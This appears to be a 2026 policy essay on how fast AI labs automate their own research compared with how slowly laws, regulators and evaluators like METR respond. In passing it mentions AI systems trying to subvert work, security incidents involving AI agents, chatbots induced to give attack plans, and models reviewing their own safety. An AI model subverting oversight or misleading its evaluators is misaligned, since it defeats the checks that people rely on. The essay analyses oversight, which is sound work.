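OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. This is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, often with several AI agents working at once. The company cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably not increase as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments. The same caution applies to all figures of this kind. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

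Figures from November show that the help is uneven. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. The 46% success rate is compatible with the September claim about much longer tasks, ones lasting days, because the "intern" works under direction and the 46% counts only unaided work.

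Counts of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work combine in the same Cobb-Douglas way as labour and compute, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the useful increase is only fourfold and the estimate drops to 2. It drops further if people now build things they wouldn't have thought worth building before. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis, which would raise the estimate.

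Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse to 2.8 gives an overall speed-up of only about 1.3, the bottom of the range METR considers plausible. The code figures are from the spring and METR's assessment runs to the end of October, so AI may have become more useful in between. The gap is still a reason not to treat the tenfold figure as established.

### Asking people and timing them

Staff estimates could capture what counts of code leave out, but they depend on how people interpret the question. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that staff felt four times as productive with its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one strict reading of that claim, under which the company would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which employees had no help from AI but could do four hours of work in every hour,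 without burnout. The author thought a speed-up of that size was very unlikely.

People report larger gains from AI when the question is looser. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people's median estimates were that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who produces three times as many charts is faster, but not three times as useful if most of the charts weren't needed. METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

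A controlled trial avoids these problems by timing people with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the trial was repeated with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. Timing had also become unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Self-reports may exaggerate the speed-up, but the best available check on them now probably underestimates it.

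### Benchmarks and open-ended research

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and much of research is not like that. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) bases a wider criticism on this difference. Companies now train models on problems with checkable answers, so scores on those problems should rise. Higher scores do not show that models are also improving at the other work that self-improvement would require.

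Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design a study, run it and interpret the results, and the human researchers who wrote the papers graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at nearly everything else. They kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed and made poor use of feedback.

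This is good evidence that the agents tested could not replace researchers. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because an assistant that cannot choose a research question can still save researchers a lot of time. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions fully on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life".

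Salvaggio also mentions that the report came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might well like to hear that a company's progress has doubled. But if Anthropic wanted to exaggerate, it is odd that its own August report suggested less acceleration than METR did.

The companies' own data also show a gap between test results and everyday work. Evaluators often describe a model by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks the model completes at a given success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons predicted from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much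 more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. So when the pace of benchmark progress doubles, the pace at which AI becomes useful for real research may increase by much less.

Benchmarks are also becoming less useful as models approach the top scores. Anthropic's have become increasingly saturated, and two weeks after the assessment METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

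### Better measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, on the principle that no single one is reliable but several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. Some track how far automation has gone, such as how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and what share of its research budget goes to computing instead of people. Others track the pace of progress, with safety research measured separately from capabilities research. A third group tracks human oversight, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how many of its errors get past review, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work.

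Together, such metrics could resolve some of the disputes about Anthropic. If code output rose eightfold and researchers now spent most of their day waiting for experiments, compute would be the likely bottleneck, whereas human attention would be the limit if they spent it reviewing AI-written code. OpenAI has begun to publish some of these metrics. The November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers code, experiments, how its researchers divide their time, how spending on agents compares with staff costs, and its own version of the capabilities index.

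Companies may not want to publish all of these numbers, so Chan and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive ones to auditors or governments in confidence. Even this can fail, as it did when METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. The check would have helped show whether safety research is getting its share of the acceleration, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

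## How long legislatures and regulators take

If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, a law that takes two years to make will arrive after about four years of progress at the old pace. According to premise 2, legislatures will not speed up to match. Lawmakers have to notice a problem, draft a bill and pass it. Agencies or standards bodies then write the detailed rules, and regulators enforce them. Recent AI laws show roughly how long each stage takes and what delays it.

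### The European Union

The European Union has been through more of these stages than the United States. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out ideas for AI rules in a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text. The dates from publication onwards come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

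| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | White Paper, February 2020 | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 14 months |
| Negotiation | Proposal | Political agreement, December 2023 | 32 months |
| Formal adoption | Political agreement | Publication, 12 July 2024 | 7 months |
| Notice before most rules apply | Publication | 2 August 2026 | 25 months |
| Extra time for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 24 months |

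The Act will therefore not apply in full until more than seven years after it was proposed. Some of that time was deliberately included to let companies prepare. The seven months between agreement and publication were spent on legal checks, translation and formal votes.

Half of the extra time for high-risk systems comes from a postponement. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, high-risk systems include those used for purposes such as scoring exams or sorting job applications, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. The rules for the first group were due on 2 August 2026 and those for products on 2 August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026, while *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) puts the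 Parliament's vote in June.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. Under the Act, regulators presume that a company following the official standards complies with the law. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and published the first standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, says the 2026 changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

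The rules that matter most for frontier companies, those on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series, were not in the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. The Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations, which were still going on when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers under them until August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. The long negotiation had one advantage, since the EU would have had to amend the Act almost at once if it had passed quickly in 2022.

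The same institutions can also move faster. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the Parliament and Council agreed to it in a little over half a year. They used the same amendment to ban AI apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. An amendment is much less work than a new law, but this one went through the same legislative procedure, which had taken more than three years for the original Act.

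### California and New York

American states have been quicker. California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, costing over $100 million. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, even when their use was low-risk.

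Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, without the first bill's duty of care. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries give officials at least a partial view of internal deployment. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 took about twelve months, but California's response as a whole took 23 because the legislature and the governor had disagreed about the first bill.

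New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, began in the state assembly in March 2025 and passed the legislature in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after its introduction.

The table converts two of these delays into progress at the old pace.

| Delay | At factor 1 | At factor 2 | At factor 10 |
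|---|---|---|---|
| California, first bill to law in effect | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 19 years |
| EU AI Act, proposal to most rules applying | 5.3 years | 10.6 years | 53 years |

These figures indicate how much the technology could change between a law's first draft and its enforcement. At a factor of 2, a Californian bill written for one generation of models could take effect several generations later. The figures do not show that any of the laws came too late, since nobody had a date by which they were needed.

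### The United States Congress

Congress noticed AI early. In March 2023 Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told a House committee that the country lacked the laws and expertise it needed. Frank Lucas, chairman of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, expected its *Artificial Intelligence* hearing that year to be one of the first of several. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, sought a bipartisan approach, but *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises him for doing much of the work behind closed doors. A Senate roadmap followed in May 2024. In December 2024 a House task force recommended an incremental approach and continued monitoring (CRA, *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*, 2024).

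At the end of November 2026, Congress still had no general law on frontier AI development. In June, a House committee had approved a bill to put the federal AI standards centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The same month, a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft for wider regulation (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026). In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but Congress did not pass them before the November elections.

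The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of the Senate from January 2027. A letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published on 19 November complains that the Senate is acting too slowly and asks for a "day-one plan" for regulation. It says Democrats could have 56 seats. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so even a united party would need Republican support. President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). All pending bills expire when the present Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

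### Laws passed within weeks

Congress has sometimes acted much faster. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The $700 billion bank rescue became law on 3 October 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, even though the House had voted down an earlier version. In March 2020 the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, passed the Senate 96 to 0 and became law two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19.

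These cases disprove any version of premise 2 in which legislatures always need years to act. They also suggest that preparation helps. Treasury officials had sketched a bank rescue in April 2008, five months before they needed one, and the Justice Department had wanted some of the Patriot Act's powers for years. Still, even a legislature this fast would find it hard to keep up if AI research moved ten times faster, because 45 days would then bring as much progress as 15 months did before.

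The Dodd-Frank Act, also a response to the 2008 crisis, is a closer match for AI regulation than the bank rescue because it imposed new rules on banks instead of giving them money. It also took far longer than the rescue, becoming law in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy. One of its best-known provisions, the Volcker rule, restricted banks from trading for their own profit, and regulators did not issue the final version until December 2013.

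Research automation might not produce a comparable shock. It happens inside companies, and it may not look dramatic at first, since most of the acceleration in Chan and colleagues' model comes late. Outsiders might see better benchmark scores or a partly redacted assessment such as METR's, but no single event that everyone sees at once. A company could create such an event by announcing that it had automated all of its research, or an employee could leak the news, but much of the acceleration might already have happened by then.

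Many visible warnings in the autumn of 2026 fell short of such a shock. Kornbluh lists several, including a Government Accountability Office test in which investigators posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Neither the test nor the polls had led to a federal law by the end of November.

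Governments would probably respond faster after a disaster, though perhaps to the wrong problem. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, lawmakers would have a much more obvious reason to regulate hacking tools than to regulate the research that improved them. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* warns that a backlash against AI could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, and gives this as a reason to prepare policy beforehand.

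### Delay from procedure and delay from disagreement

Congress can pass large laws in weeks when its members agree, so procedure explains little of the more than three and a half years since the first hearings. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a narrow AI law, also passed quickly with broad support. It requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. Senators introduced it in June 2024 and had to start again when a new Congress met in January 2025, but the House passed it 409 to 2 and it became law that May.

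No approach to frontier AI has a majority in Congress. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions with nearly opposite aims. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans would limit the pace of AI development. Pragmatic members of both parties would strengthen American leadership in AI and speed up its adoption. The think tank favours innovation and describes the second group in more flattering terms, but the division is real enough. Faster procedures would bring the two sides to a vote sooner but would not give either a majority.

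Disagreement among legislators weakens speed as an explanation of why Congress has not acted, because only procedural delay is a matter of speed. Slowing AI research would give agencies time to finish their rules, but it would not by itself make legislators agree, and a law to slow research would first have to get through the same disagreement. Some legislators may also have good reasons to oppose a bill, in which case the system is working as intended.

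The two kinds of delay are harder to separate in practice, because procedure decides how much agreement a law needs. In the US Senate, 41 members can block a bill that would pass on a simple majority. Elections, the usual way to settle a lasting disagreement, come at fixed intervals. Americans elect a new House every two years, and if AI progress sped up tenfold, those two years would bring as much progress as twenty years at the old pace. Political delay therefore also depends partly on the calendar, though working harder can't shorten it.

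### Ways to shorten the response

A legislature can save time by passing a framework law, which sets out general duties and leaves the technical details to an agency. The agency can then update the details without another vote. Kornbluh describes a plan from Senator Mark Kelly under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. NIST would work with the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, and they would have six months to publish the standards. If AI progress had doubled in speed, those six months would bring as much progress as a year did before.

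Six months could become several years, as happened with the EU's standards. To guard against this, Kornbluh proposes writing default rules into the law that take effect if an agency misses a deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from burying untreated waste after set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards. The agency finished the last of the standards in May 1990, the month of the final deadline. A default rule puts pressure on an agency, but the legislature can still postpone it. The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready, and lawmakers postponed them.

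Delegation also needs an agency able to do the work. NIST hosts the federal centre that tests AI models, but Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that NIST builds consensus standards and is not a regulator. Companies take part in the centre's tests voluntarily, and Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, against $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. The Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. It has also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law, so an agency that writes rules in six months may then spend much longer defending them in court.

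*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a different way to stop laws from going out of date, which is to regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating models with particular properties. A company might come under the law once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount.

The main example is SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations, which the bill's supporters meant as a rough marker for the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released early versions of o1, which gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning and from spending longer on each answer. The small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. A regulator could update the number,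 but would first have to settle what counts as training compute, such as whether to include failed runs or the compute used to generate training data.

Automated research would make thresholds based on training compute work even less well. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a regulated model that helps its developer find a more efficient design, so that the next model uses too little compute for the law to cover it, although it may be more capable. If the threshold were based on the company instead, the developer would stay under the law. The law could also cover the company's internal practices before it releases any model, such as how it protects research secrets or guards against sabotage by insiders.

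Company thresholds also have gaps. If automated research made frontier development much cheaper, a small firm could build a dangerous system without spending enough to come under the law. The spending threshold would also need updating, though changing one figure is easier than redefining training compute. SB 53 combines the approaches by covering developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserving its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither design makes the first law pass sooner, but both save time later because the legislature does not have to start again when the technology changes.

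Other proposals would change how Congress itself works on AI. Many committees share responsibility for the subject, each with its own hearings and priorities. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján called in September for a bipartisan select committee, a Senate committee set up for a particular purpose, so that Congress could keep pace with the technology. Hickenlooper suggested a similar committee in his November letter. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress calls for a joint committee of House and Senate members to deal with automated AI research in particular, a threat it considers urgent enough to justify decisive action. A joint committee could spare the two chambers from holding separate inquiries and then reconciling separate bills.

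Baird would start with a commission of legislators, former officials, company representatives and independent experts, which would have six months to make its first report. She cites the period after the 2001 attacks, when a private task force took about six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence, and agencies began to act on it before Congress did. But Congress did not pass the main law reorganising the intelligence agencies until December 2004, 39 months after the attacks. The EU took about as long to get from proposing its AI Act to publishing it.

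The time a joint committee saves depends on its powers. In August 2011, Congress gave a joint committee of twelve members, six from each party, until 23 November to agree on a plan to reduce the federal deficit. Their bill would have gone to a vote in both chambers without amendments or a filibuster, the Senate tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. These rules removed most of the procedural delay, but two days before the deadline, the committee's leaders announced that its members could not agree.

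## How long evaluators take to test and to warn

Any rule with a threshold, in a law or a company's policy, depends on somebody finding out when a model has crossed it. Companies do most of the testing themselves, and outside evaluators such as METR check their conclusions. Outside evaluators first negotiate access to models, data and staff. They then build or choose tests, run them and interpret the results. The company removes confidential material before the evaluators publish.

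Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration is a good case for studying how long evaluators take to test and to warn, because both the company and METR have published assessments of it. The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company plans to take as its models improve. Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026 as having two conditions, both of which must be met. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that AI automating the research is the cause, rather than more computing power or some other input.

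Anthropic regards the doubling as a possible early warning of something much worse. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Anthropic worries most that automation could compound until AI advances within a year by the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scale-up. The company also uses the threshold as a deadline for several projects, including ambitious security research and a central log of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for problems. Mowshowitz thought in August that Anthropic was not close to finishing them all. If Anthropic is late to recognise that its models have crossed the threshold, it could miss the deadline without knowing.

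### The dispute over the threshold

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, covering the models it had on 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company concluded it had not yet met the threshold but was less confident of this than before.

METR also read a private version, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more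 informative than "less than two".

On 5 November, about sixteen weeks after the July date, METR published its own conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. That week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

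These positions differ less than they seem to. The difference between 1.97 and 2 does not matter for safety, and METR called the crossing plausible but did not claim it had happened. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

The definition also leaves room to argue either way about whether Anthropic meets it. The baseline for METR's twofold estimate included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace, which would give a smaller factor. But Anthropic meets the first condition even if it only expects a doubling, and the second requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

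The measurement is too imprecise to settle such a dispute anyway. If the margin of error around METR's main estimate of 1.9 grew in proportion to it, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the lower end of its confidence interval passed 2. A company or regulator that waits for clear proof of a doubling will therefore get it only after progress has more than doubled.

### Where the sixteen weeks went

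The dates of the reports and of METR's access show how the time divides up.

| Stage | End date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic prepares its report on the 15 July models | 14 August | 30 days |
| METR studies the data and interviews staff | 29 October | 76 days |
| METR finishes and publishes its findings | 5 November | 7 days |

METR's access began on 12 August, two days before the public report came out. The whole process took 113 days. If AI progress became twice as fast, 113 days would bring as much progress as 32 weeks did before the speedup. If it became ten times as fast, they would bring about three years' worth.

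METR published only a week after its access ended, so Anthropic's redactions seem to have limited the evidence available to readers more than they delayed publication. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". However, some of the discussion about redactions may have taken place during the earlier weeks, and neither organisation has published a timetable for it.

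METR's review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had more visible steps. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the official review began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a confidential supplement. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. One version covered the report as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. The review was published in May.

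The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR finished it, Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview, which was much more capable, so the review no longer applied to the company's best model.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to show it. METR was reassured partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That kind of evidence takes months to gather, and it will never exist for a model that a company doesn't release.

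A much lighter review was only 16 days faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different part of the August report for METR, working only from the company's internal version. They published on 20 October, 67 days after the public report, compared with 83 days for the review that drew on interviews and confidential data. These figures measure elapsed time, not hours worked, but they suggest that much of the delay comes from scheduling, drafts and waiting for replies, which a smaller workload would not remove.

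### Tests that wear out

Evaluators also need tests that distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. A saturated benchmark, on which models score close to 100%, can show that a model is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better it is.

By February, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. The company instead relied mainly on the staff survey that METR criticised, which asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest option was a chance below 50% within three months, which METR pointed out could mean anything from 0% to almost 50%. Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. In August, the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" although its best task-based tests had saturated as well, according to *Anthropic's August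 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is.

Anthropic has built a harder test, CoBench, from research problems that its own staff had already solved. The model has to find the root cause of each problem, and the company left out those that Mythos Preview solved reliably. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench can therefore still measure progress, but only Anthropic has the records needed to build a test like it. Its results can also differ from those of other measures. On Anthropic's capabilities index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress.

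Faster progress shortens the useful life of every new test. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. Suppose evaluators spend six months building a test from tasks eight times as long as models can complete when the work begins. Models catch up after three doublings, which would have taken about 21 months at the old rate and take about 12 at the new one. The finished test is therefore useful for about six months instead of 15.

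| Doubling time of task length | Time until models catch up | Useful life after six months of building |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | None |

The six months and the factor of eight are invented, but longer tasks do tend to take longer to prepare. Evaluators have to know how long skilled people need for each task. If they measure this by having people do the work, calibrating a month-long task takes at least a month.

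Cybersecurity tests have become too easy for AI models particularly fast. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. By December, models had beaten the hardest range too. The institute can reuse a range for every new model, but once models have beaten the hardest one, it has to design another before it can measure further progress.

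### What evaluators cannot see

Evaluators who test only public models miss the ones companies use internally. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily when the public learned of it on 14 August. The company did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The November update on research-related capabilities by Kinniment and colleagues was based on tests of public models. Even during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

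Public benchmark scores gave outsiders little warning. In August, independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration, as the Institute for Progress (IFP) notes in its policy report. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had reached the early-warning threshold in July.

Anthropic reviews a model before staff begin using it widely. Mowshowitz reports that this review is much shorter than the one before public release and consists mostly of discussions among key people at the company. Most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. For Model 2, the company began with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls. Outsiders can also examine internal models if companies agree. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint assessment in the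 spring.

Outsiders may also learn about incidents late. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI apparently knew about one security incident involving its AI agents many months before it became public around the start of September.

Companies sometimes notice their own problems late. Anthropic disclosed in August that a filter meant to block misuse had contained a gap for eleven months. It then raised its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", so readers had relied on the wrong rating for half a year. Anthropic also discovered three security incidents in its own tests only when events at OpenAI led it to search old records.

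A duty to report incidents promptly would have shortened OpenAI's delay but not Anthropic's, because Anthropic hadn't noticed the problem. Finding such problems sooner requires better monitoring within the company or outsiders with enough access to look for them.

Evaluators can work fairly quickly once an incident is public. On 26 August, METR published an outside investigation of a security incident at OpenAI. It mostly covered events from 7 to 13 July, about six weeks earlier. To publish this quickly, METR left out some earlier incidents and did not assess OpenAI's own investigation.

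### Staff, money and authority

Few people do this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the largest arrangement of its kind so far at Anthropic, which involves six people. The time they spend on one company reduces the time they have for others.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges thinks that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could take away any authority it has, and that it is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In Gyges's view, an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

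METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier companies, and the social ties did not stop its November review from contradicting Anthropic's public position on a matter the company was describing to investors at the time. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and if it ended METR's access, METR could only tell the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in overseeing Anthropic, can request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so for the August report.

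A government centre could have more authority and a steadier budget. IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing centre, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. Kornbluh puts the centre's present budget at about $10 million, so the recommended amount is about eight times as much. More staff could build several tests and assess several companies at once, but they would still have to wait for a company to grant access or answer questions.

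Funding would also take time to produce better methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make their safety claims in a standard form that an auditor could confirm or reject. Unlike financial auditors, who can apply existing accounting rules, AI evaluators often have to devise the rules during the assessment, which takes longer and makes the verdict easier to dispute.

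### Ways to warn sooner

Putting evaluators inside the company permanently can save time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this in September 2026, citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

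Embedded evaluators do not have to renegotiate access for each report, and they can follow a model from its first internal use. But they still depend on the company when they want to publish. For the two earlier METR reviews, Anthropic could veto publication, though it never did. In November, Anthropic could make redactions, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has legal powers that the bank cannot withdraw. Mowshowitz would use a similar power by having Congress subpoena the company for the full findings.

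Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, considers expertise and repeatable tests as important as access. A repeatable test lets a second team check the first team's results, and reusing it on the next model saves time.

More frequent reporting would help too. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and each covers events up to about a month before publication. If a model crossed a threshold the day after a report's cut-off, readers might not find out for seven months with a six-month cycle, or four months with a three-month cycle. If AI progress were twice as fast, seven months would bring as much progress as fourteen did before. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly review for policymakers, ran into the same problem. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they added interim updates because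 the field was moving too quickly for one report a year.

Companies could also release a few indicators continuously. In its spring review, METR suggested that Anthropic track its algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which might show a change before a finished model does. Frequent figures would still leave some delay, because it takes several data points to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. METR had about a year of scores from after October 2025 when it made its estimate. Requiring less evidence before warning would produce earlier warnings but also more false ones.

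The remaining option is to automate the evaluation. AI systems could write new test problems, run them and analyse the results, so that testing speeds up along with research. Anthropic has tried a version of this. Its August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, and Mowshowitz found that Claude raised one of the concerns he had. But a model's review is weak evidence of its own safety, since any flaw that makes the model unsafe could also make its review unreliable. Evaluators would need a system they have separate reasons to trust.

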